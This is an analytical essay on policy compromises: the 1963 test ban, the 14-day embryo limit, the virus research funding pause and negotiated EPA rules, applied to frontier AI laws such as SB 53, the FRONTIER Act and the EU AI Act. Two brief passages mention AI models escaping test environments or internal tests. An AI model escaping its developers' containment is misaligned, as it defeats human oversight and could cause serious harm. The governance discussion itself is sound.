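The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva in October 1958 on ending nuclear tests, but they soon disagreed about how to detect violations. Other countries could pick up an explosion in the air or the sea from outside Soviet borders, but an underground test produces a tremor that may look like an earthquake. In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an American participant recalls that his side would not accept a plan without on-site inspections to check any suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph".

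The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection, while the Americans insisted that nobody should have a veto, according to a United Nations history. New data then convinced the Americans that underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had thought.

By early 1963 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had indicated in December 1962 that he might accept two or three, according to IAEA records. The United States had lowered its demand from between 10 and 20 to seven, according to the campaign group Science for Peace. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American record, notes that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many were necessary.

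Compromising on five inspections was harder than it looks in hindsight, because Americans who expected cheating saw each inspection as a chance to catch it, while Soviet leaders saw each one as an opportunity for spying. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that better seismology had already made the American demand unwarranted, though the U.S. government still maintained that the Soviets could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons.

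The negotiators ended the argument by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and in February 1960 it proposed a phased treaty that would begin with such a ban. The Soviet Union refused both proposals; Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records the second refusal. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban (Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The three governments then negotiated the treaty in 10 days, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

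The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect on October 10, 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries may test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves their territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

MacDonald (2013), in *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, points out that the signatories moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more over the following decades. The treaty therefore did a lot to reduce radioactive fallout but much less to slow the arms race. Science for Peace argues that the two leaders missed a chance to hold back tactical warheads, neutron bombs and missiles with multiple warheads.

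In the 1980s, President Reagan said that verification problems had forced the United States to withdraw from talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden replied that on-site inspections were no longer necessary. If they were right, seismologists' ability to identify small underground explosions had removed the original objection, but a ban still didn't follow, probably because some officials wanted to keep developing weapons. Governments agreed on a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States is one of those that haven't.

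Countries can detect another country's atmospheric nuclear test without its help, but a data centre training a large AI model looks from outside like any other busy data centre. Verifying even the easy part of a ban on AI training would therefore require inspectors or monitored chips.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After doctors began to create embryos outside the body to treat infertility, the British government asked a sixteen-person committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Some people thought an embryo deserved the same protection as a child, while others thought research on early embryos was no worse than research on other human tissue. The committee was divided at first but agreed that doctors could not improve fertility treatment without embryo research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*.

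The members still had to decide when embryo research should stop. At a meeting on November 9, 1983, they chose the formation of the primitive streak, a line that appears in the embryo at around 14 days (Franklin, 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*). Their 1984 report recommended making it a crime to use a live embryo in research after that point. A US government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, but it never became law there, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

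The committee defended its choice of the streak by arguing that an embryo can split into twins until about when the streak appears, so before then it isn't a unique individual. Critics on both sides found this weak. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, which opposes the research, calls the argument dubious. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* objects that no individual could develop from an embryo in a research laboratory. It adds that many people wrongly believe the limit marks the start of the nervous system, although the first sign of one appears on about day 17.

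According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, UK Members of Parliament had to choose between banning all embryo research and permitting it within limits. In 1990 they permitted it, with a limit of 14 days. Researchers got legal permission, and opponents, whose views had a lot of support at the time, got a firm end point. No common moral theory requires a limit of 14 days. Someone who believes that life is sacred from fertilisation would allow no days at all, and someone who cares only about the capacity to feel pain could allow many more. The limit was an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people could accept the number without agreeing on the reasons for it.

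The 14-day limit was also easy to enforce, because an inspector needed only a calendar and the laboratory's records. Warnock wanted a fixed period because people could argue about a stage of development (Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*). She remarked that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep and examine records (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). The law forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, not counting time in a freezer.

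For decades the 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory stopped almost nobody. When the two committees proposed it, scientists could keep embryos alive there for only a few days, according to a blog by the company Pregistry. Australia put the limit into law in 2002, and researchers followed it even in places that had no such law, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day limit should be extended to 28 days*.

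In 2016 two research teams reported keeping embryos alive for up to 13 days. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* notes that this led some commentators to call for a longer limit, which could help researchers understand miscarriage and infertility. Henry Greely, a law professor quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, replied that year that he saw no politically acceptable line after 14 days. Several commentators have since proposed 28 days, but opponents can reasonably ask why that limit would hold once scientists could keep embryos alive for 27.

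The British limit was nevertheless still 14 days in May 2026, when another bioethicist called for 28. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), an interim briefing from a review of the rule, draws no conclusions about changing it.

The 14-day limit on embryo research still applies at about the stage of development Parliament intended in 1990, because embryos develop at the same rate now as they did then. A compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, since developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

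### The pause in funding for virus research

In 2012 two groups of scientists announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The news led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The experiments were an example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. Supporters said such experiments show which viruses might cause a pandemic and help people prepare. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

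The moratorium on H5N1 research ended without resolving that dispute. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* explains that a series of safety failures at US government laboratories in 2014 made officials reconsider. On October 17 the government stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air.

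The pause applied only to federal funding. But the government also asked researchers to stop voluntarily, "whether federally funded or not", according to Labroots' *Studies on potential pandemic pathogens put on pause*. Scientists could still study and test naturally occurring strains unless they had reason to expect the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

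Officials therefore had to predict an experiment's outcome. For example, a team might propose growing a natural virus in a series of animals to test a vaccine. The team might say that it was only studying the strain, and a critic might reply that the virus would adapt to its new hosts, but neither could prove the point from the research proposal.

The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on this kind of research, according to Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. A federal advisory board, the NSABB (2014), was to assess the risks and benefits, with public meetings to gather other views. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) gave 2015 as the expected end of the process. The process took until December 2017, more than three years after the pause began.

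The government then replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. Before the Department of Health and Human Services funded an experiment likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus, a committee of officials would consider whether the benefits justified the risk. The new policy met the condition for ending the pause, but it didn't settle how much risk was acceptable, so officials had to decide that case by case.

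The dispute returned during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people argued about whether the virus had come from a laboratory and whether American money had paid for risky work in China. In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered it replaced and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new one was ready. The first pause, more than ten years earlier, had much the same restart condition.

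The US government could stop much of the virus research by not paying for it. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so withholding research grants would hardly slow it down.

### Coglianese's study of negotiated rules

An American agency normally drafts a regulation, invites comments and issues a final version, and anyone who objects can sue. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings companies, campaign groups and other affected parties together in a committee to agree on a draft. Congress endorsed the method in 1990. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

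Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked whether they were right. He looked for every negotiated rulemaking that federal agencies had announced between 1983 and 1996, and found 67. Agencies had finished 35, abandoned 13 before the parties reached a consensus, and still had 19 pending. He then compared the negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the method most, with the agency's ordinary rules.

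| Measure | Ordinary EPA rules | 12 finished negotiated rules | With 3 pending rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,108 days | 1,013 days | 1,129 days |
| Median time | 872 days | 777 days | 1,104 days |
| Share challenged in court | 26 percent of all rules, 35 percent of significant ones | 50 percent | Not applicable |

The figures for how long ordinary rules took come from an earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, in which they found that negotiation saved 11 months. But their study included only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. Coglianese added the three pending rules by assuming, generously, that the EPA finished them at the end of 1996.

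His method also favoured negotiation by starting the clock when the agency announced that it would negotiate, while Kerwin and Furlong started it when work began inside the agency. For their four rules, this made a difference of 131 days. If the other negotiated rules took as much preparation, the average for the 12 finished rules rises to 1,144 days, slightly more than for ordinary rules.

Supporters had compared the lawsuit rate for negotiated rules with a widely repeated claim that people challenged 80 percent of EPA rules in court. Coglianese traced the claim to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Court records show the much lower rates in the table. The 35 percent figure, for significant rules under two major environmental laws, is the fairer comparison because agencies don't negotiate trivial rules.

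Six lawsuits over 12 negotiated rules are stronger evidence against the supporters' promise of less litigation than they are evidence that negotiation increases it. If the true rate were 35 percent, six or more of the 12 rules would end up in court about 21 percent of the time by chance, so the result doesn't prove that negotiation causes litigation. But a government report had claimed a rate of 20 percent for negotiated rules, and if that were true, six or more would end up in court only about 2 percent of the time.

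Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had taken part in the negotiations. An asbestos industry group signed an agreement on removing asbestos from schools and then challenged the rule based on it. Companies that had not taken part also sued. The EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol with car makers, oil companies and environmental groups, but not with the companies that transport fuel in tank trucks, which sued because the rule made them liable for bad fuel. Brazil and Venezuela later defeated part of the same rule at the World Trade Organization. A separate committee on furniture coatings reached agreement partly by listing some other chemicals as "of potential concern", and the makers of those chemicals, who were not on the committee, sued.

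Philip Harter, a lawyer who had done much to develop the method, called the findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that counting from the first government notice makes a negotiation look longer than it is, because an agency may publish that notice long before it decides to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he hadn't counted from those early notices. Harter also pointed out that a new law had delayed a rule on leaks from chemical equipment. Coglianese agreed but said that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

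In a later exchange, Harter argued that Coglianese had ignored differences between lawsuits and that negotiated rules were better in any case. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2001) rejected both points and said that Harter had no credible evidence of better rules. Harter was partly right about the lawsuits, because most of the objections to the equipment rule concerned sections that the committee hadn't negotiated. Leaving that rule out of the count of lawsuits would reduce the total to five of 12, or 42 percent, which is still higher than the rate for ordinary significant rules.

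*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) offers some evidence for Harter's other point. It reports that people who had negotiated EPA rules learned more, thought better of the results and found the outcome more legitimate than people who had taken part in ordinary rulemaking, although small groups struggled with the cost of taking part. Langbein had helped carry out the underlying research, and the participants were judging their own work. Their satisfaction is valuable, but it is weak evidence of what the truck companies thought.

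The EPA could write its own rule if a committee failed to agree, so companies had a good reason to negotiate. If members of Congress fail to agree on frontier AI, the usual result is no federal rule, which some of the parties prefer.

### Which compromises lasted

| Case | Was the line easy to observe? | Did it bind anyone at first? | What brought the dispute back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Yes, from other countries | Yes, but the signatories could test underground | The underground tests it left out |
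| 14-day limit | Yes, from laboratory records | Hardly anyone | Embryos that survived for 13 days |
| Virus funding pause | No, because officials had to predict results | Yes, at once | A pandemic, and disagreement over acceptable risk |
| Negotiated EPA rules | It varied by rule | Usually, because companies had to pay to comply | Disputed details, and people left out of the talks |

The two limits that lasted, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and on growing embryos past 14 days, were both easy to monitor and initially required little sacrifice, so it's impossible to tell from these cases which mattered more. Requiring little sacrifice clearly helps at the beginning. American and Soviet weapons designers could go on testing underground, and embryologists gave up experiments they couldn't yet do. But researchers have kept to the 14-day limit since 2016, when it began to rule out work they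 could do, and the superpowers never went back to testing in the atmosphere. It probably helped that anyone who broke either rule could expect to be caught.

The embryo rule's observable limit also kept later arguments narrow. People who want to change the rule argue about whether the limit should be 14 days or 28, and both limits are clear. By contrast, officials who had to decide whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous could disagree about what their rule covered as well as whether it was a good one.

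AI negotiators might try to copy the embryo limit by forbidding something nobody can do yet. A training limit of 10^27 operations would have constrained no known developer in February 2025, but at the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, developers would have reached it in about six months. Embryo researchers took 32 years after the Warnock report to culture embryos to within a day of their limit.

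## Judging whether a compromise settled the dispute or put it off

When the superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nobody could know that they would never go back to testing in the atmosphere. Anyone judging an AI law in its first year also can't know whether the dispute will reopen, but can learn a good deal from the law's text and from what the parties have done since it passed.

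### A procedure for any text

1. List the questions the parties disagreed about, and mark those that the text resolves.
2. For each remaining question, find out who decides it, by when, and what applies if nobody acts.
3. Check whether the side that lost on a question complies, sues or seeks repeal.
4. Ask whether the rule will produce evidence that could change somebody's mind.
5. Ask whether serious harm, or one company's hold on the market, could become irreversible before anyone answers the open questions.

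The list of disputed issues has to come from the parties' demands before the deal, because a law rarely mentions what its drafters left out. The text of New York's RAISE Act, for example, doesn't show that the legislature had once passed a ban on unsafe releases. Nobody now has the job of deciding whether to ban them, so the negotiators dropped the question rather than deferring it, leaving release decisions to developers.

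Each question needs its own verdict, because a single law can settle some and defer others, as New York's does.

Compliance is weak evidence of a settlement if the rule requires very little. For example, researchers' compliance with the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab proved little until 2016, when the limit began to rule out work they could do. What a lawsuit shows also depends on what it challenges. A company that challenges the size of a fine in court has more or less accepted the law, while one that challenges the state's right to regulate AI has not.

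Asking each side beforehand what result would change its mind can show whether evidence could settle the dispute. A count of how often AI models escape test environments might persuade a sceptic. A few years without a catastrophe would persuade hardly anyone, since both sides expect that.

Market power can become irreversible less noticeably than harm can. If most hospitals and banks came to depend on one company's model, a commerce secretary would hesitate to suspend it, even with full legal power to do so.

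### Five compromises judged

| Compromise | What it resolves | Who decides the rest, and the default | What the losing side does | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU tiers | Frontier developers have binding duties | Companies set their own risk limits, which the AI Office can challenge | Most leading developers signed the code, and France, Germany and Italy have stopped resisting | Settled on binding duties, because the losers act on them. Deferred on acceptable risk, because nobody has set a limit |
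| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | The legislature decides on audits and release bans, and until it acts there are none | Trade groups ask Congress for one national rule | Close to settled on publishing and reporting, because federal bills repeat these duties. Unsettled on which government enforces them |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The largest developers need audits and a licensed evaluator | Evaluators judge acceptable risk, and without the act state laws continue | Sponsors and industry still dispute preemption | No settlement yet, because it is only a bill. If it passed, it would defer acceptable risk to the evaluators |
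| Nine-month research lag | How old a model must be before it helps with AI research | Nobody decides how safe the model has to be, so it can help after nine months | Unknown, because it is only a proposal | Deferral, because it buys time without a decision at the end |
| A company's voluntary pause | Whether one company does certain work now | The company decides when to restart | Rivals can carry on | Deferral, because the company can end it alone |

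The judgment about binding duties in Europe is the least likely of these to change. It would need revision if a court ruled that the AI Act doesn't cover a model that escapes from an internal test, since developers would then have no binding duties during internal testing, where some of the worst accidents have begun.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would defer the question of acceptable risk with some care. Under the U.S. House text, an evaluator must get its tests and methods approved before it receives a licence. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Evaluators would therefore have a reason to be strict and to put their objections in writing, and Congress could use those objections to decide what a fixed standard should contain. Agreement on some of the bill may already be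 close. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits.

The research lag would give outsiders some warning, but if users found something alarming in the eighth month, no official would have the job of extending the wait.

A voluntary pause does the least to win the other parties' agreement. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, found that reactions to Amodei's September essay on pacing ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to saying it didn't go nearly far enough. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A pause may still be useful, but a company that pauses for safety can't assume that anyone else will believe that is its reason.

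### Why drafters leave questions open

Constitution writers face a clearer case of this problem, since they usually can't supervise the people who finish their work. In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) examined 981 national constitutions and found that 59 percent explicitly left at least one of 120 listed issues to ordinary legislation. They explain this by decision costs, which are the time and conflict it takes to agree, and error costs, which are what people lose when a decision turns out badly. Leaving a question to a later legislature can reduce both. The drafters need to agree only that somebody should regulate the matter, and the legislature will know more when it decides.

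AI legislators have two reasons to put off deciding how much risk to allow. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors can't get every member of Congress to accept one level, and even if they could, they might choose the wrong one.

Deferral worked as intended in South Africa. The drafters of its 1996 constitution left much of land reform to legislation, and the government later changed who received land grants as evidence came in about which kinds of farm survived, though many supporters of land reform disliked the change. Across their whole sample, Ginsburg and Dixon found that constitutions that left more to legislation tended to last longer, even after allowing for differences in wealth, democracy and ethnic division. But drafters may also leave more to legislatures they already trust, so deferral may not be the only reason those constitutions lasted.

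Deferring a decision fails when nobody makes it later. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 new laws. A fragmented Congress failed to pass many of them, and presidents, courts and state governments settled some of the questions instead. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law needed to create them was never enacted, and the resulting gridlock helped lead to a coup in 1973.

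The drafters of Australia's constitution avoided this danger by writing interim rules on federal elections that applied until Parliament replaced them. Parliament took one year to legislate on who could vote and seventeen on voting procedure, and the delay did no practical damage. If an AI law leaves a safety standard to an agency, its most important provision may be the rule developers must follow until the standard exists.

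A review can also come too early or too late. Iraq's constitution required a committee to propose amendments within four months, while the factions were still fighting over the same issues, and forming the committee took nearly a year. In Canada, a clause that lets legislatures override some rights was bitterly controversial in 1982, but by 2006 so many people saw it as part of the system that a proposal to restrict it found little support.

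Drafters may also misjudge who will hold the power they create. In the 1990s, Taiwan's opposition party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliament. It then won the presidency in 2000 and had to govern under those limits. Democrats who give the commerce secretary power to suspend AI models are giving it to Trump's appointee until January 2029 and to an unknown person after that. Both parties should ask whether they would accept the same clause with their opponents in charge.

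### Agreement, or only a balance of power

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls describes a modus vivendi, an agreement that resembles a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each side keeps its word because breaking it wouldn't benefit it, but each would take more if circumstances changed. His historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so toleration would have ended wherever either side became dominant.

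Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. They would keep to those principles even if they gained the power to abandon them. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a constitution, and a deadline for incident reports hardly needs that kind of support. But his test is still useful for AI laws, because power shifts and anyone can then see whether the parties keep to the compromise.

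The November 2026 election was such a shift in power. In June, according to DLA Piper, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had argued that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". Lau and colleagues report that after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan moved to a federal floor that Obernolte has not accepted. The July bargain on preemption therefore mostly reflected the balance of power at the time. We learn less from the election about the safety duties, because it strengthened the party that wanted more of them. Rawls's test will apply to those duties only when people who dislike them have the power to remove them.

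The EU's rules for general-purpose models have passed a version of the test. In 2025 and 2026 pressure favoured industry, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but it kept the duties on frontier model developers and the date for enforcing them. An incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a rule for different reasons, may be enough to explain why it kept both.

Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could develop into something better, as people who first accepted a rule out of weakness came to value how it worked. A truce over AI is therefore worth having if the parties use it to gain experience. Dixon and Issacharoff see a similar possibility in courts that put off difficult rulings, but warn that this sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict (*Living to Fight Another Day*, 2016).

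### When it is worth waiting

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make the best-developed case for putting off restrictions on AI in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026). They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. Some government oversight will then be unavoidable, they argue, and governments need years to build the ability to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to make good ones.

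The preparation would include reporting duties, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security against theft, and hiring. Most of it would hardly slow developers. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. The main cost is public money, and they think the stakes justify funding even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted.

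They also want an agency to define which models a law covers, so it can update the definition quickly. SB 1047 would have set part of its definition in the statute by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Changing the $100 million threshold would have taken another bill.

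Winter and Bullock also advise people who want a ban or strict licensing to support preparation for now, since such laws have no realistic chance of passing soon. Because of Trump's veto, that is still true of a ban. Any strict law would need inspectors, so advocates lose little by helping to hire them. But legislators who have funded a testing institute may feel they have dealt with the problem.

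Timing is the weak point of their plan. If Congress funded an agency in early 2027 and it took three years to become competent, it would be ready in 2030. The AI Futures Project's members have median forecasts for the full automation of software engineering that range from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, the agency could be ready only after the decisions it was meant to inform had been made.

Australia's interim rules suggest a way to reduce that risk. Congress could fund the agency and also impose a modest restriction until the agency replaces it, such as Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used for AI research. Winter and Bullock might object that this slows innovation on the basis of a forecast. But deferral is only worthwhile if someone can still act on what they learn, and a legislator who is unsure how long that will be possible has good reason to accept a slight slowdown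 in exchange for extra time.

### Whether to compromise over extinction

Some safety advocates think compromise is a mistake because half a safeguard may not halve the risk of extinction. Suppose six companies are each building a dangerous system, and a law makes three of the systems perfectly safe. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the law cuts the total risk by about half, from 5.9 to 3.0 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total falls only from 98.4 to 87.5 percent. Partial coverage therefore reduces the total risk by a smaller proportion when each system is more dangerous, so people who expect the worst are right to see less value in it.

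A half-measure can also be useless in itself. A six-month pause may end before researchers finish the work needed to make a model safe, and a rule that covers only large companies may push dangerous research into small ones.

In *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson make the general case for compromise, which they define as an agreement in which each side gives something up to improve on the status quo from its own point of view. Legislators who refuse every such agreement are left with the existing law instead of the one they want. In AI policy, that usually means companies decide for themselves. An advocate should therefore compare a weak law with the likely result of refusing it.

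Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent with no law, 16 percent with a weak law and 2 percent with a strong one. If she refuses the weak law and holds out with a 10 percent chance of winning the strong one, the expected risk is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 percent. She should take the weak law, even if doing so rules out the strong one. Holding out is better only if her chance of success is above 4 ÷ 18, or about 22 percent. If taking the weak law doesn't change that chance, she has no reason to refuse it.

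Gutmann and Thompson draw on cases such as the American tax reform of 1986, which later Congresses amended, but nobody could amend an AI law after human extinction. This doesn't change the calculation, but it makes it much more important to ask whether a weak law would use up the time or political support that a stronger one needs.

In a more absolute version of the objection, extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny probability of it would outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that a halt in democracies might not lower the long-term risk if research continued in authoritarian states. If halting and continuing could both end in catastrophe, people have to compare probabilities again, and they can bargain over those. The reply doesn't show that the risks are equal, though, and someone who thinks AI is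 by far the larger danger can still demand large concessions.

Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should refuse some agreements whatever they would gain. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. An AI company that accepts a 1 percent risk in the hope of curing diseases isn't running such a regime, so his test wouldn't rule out bargaining with it. The test could matter more in talks with dictatorships. An agreement on the pace of AI would be rotten if, in exchange, democracies supplied a government with systems it uses to terrorise a minority.

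Someone could extend Margalit's idea to say that nobody may trade away other people's survival without their consent. It then matters what the advocate is agreeing to. If she votes for incident reports, she can still oppose the release of dangerous models the next day. But a vote for a clause that takes away the states' power to ban such releases helps to remove a protection, so it is much harder to defend on her own principles, even if the whole package slightly lowers the risk.

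### Whether a thin rule leads to a heavy one

Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry. They may not mind publishing a safety plan, but they expect that requirement to lead to audits, then licensing, then a ban. New York's shorter reporting deadline and Illinois's audits give them some evidence. Winter and Bullock also concede that a regulator with new powers may start to see problems that don't exist, and that rules are often hard to reverse.

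But rules have also become less strict. Governors stopped release bans in California and New York, the EU has postponed part of its law, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Each new duty has needed its own majority, and opponents have often blocked it.

Opponents of a thin rule also have to consider what happens if they defeat it. Winter and Bullock argue that a government without expertise or suitable powers is likely to react to an emergency harshly and clumsily. Something like this may have happened in June 2026, when the American government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would at least have let Anthropic demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

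Supporters can reassure opponents by writing limits into the law, such as the FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may raise its thresholds but not lower them. But under that rule, the law could miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improve.
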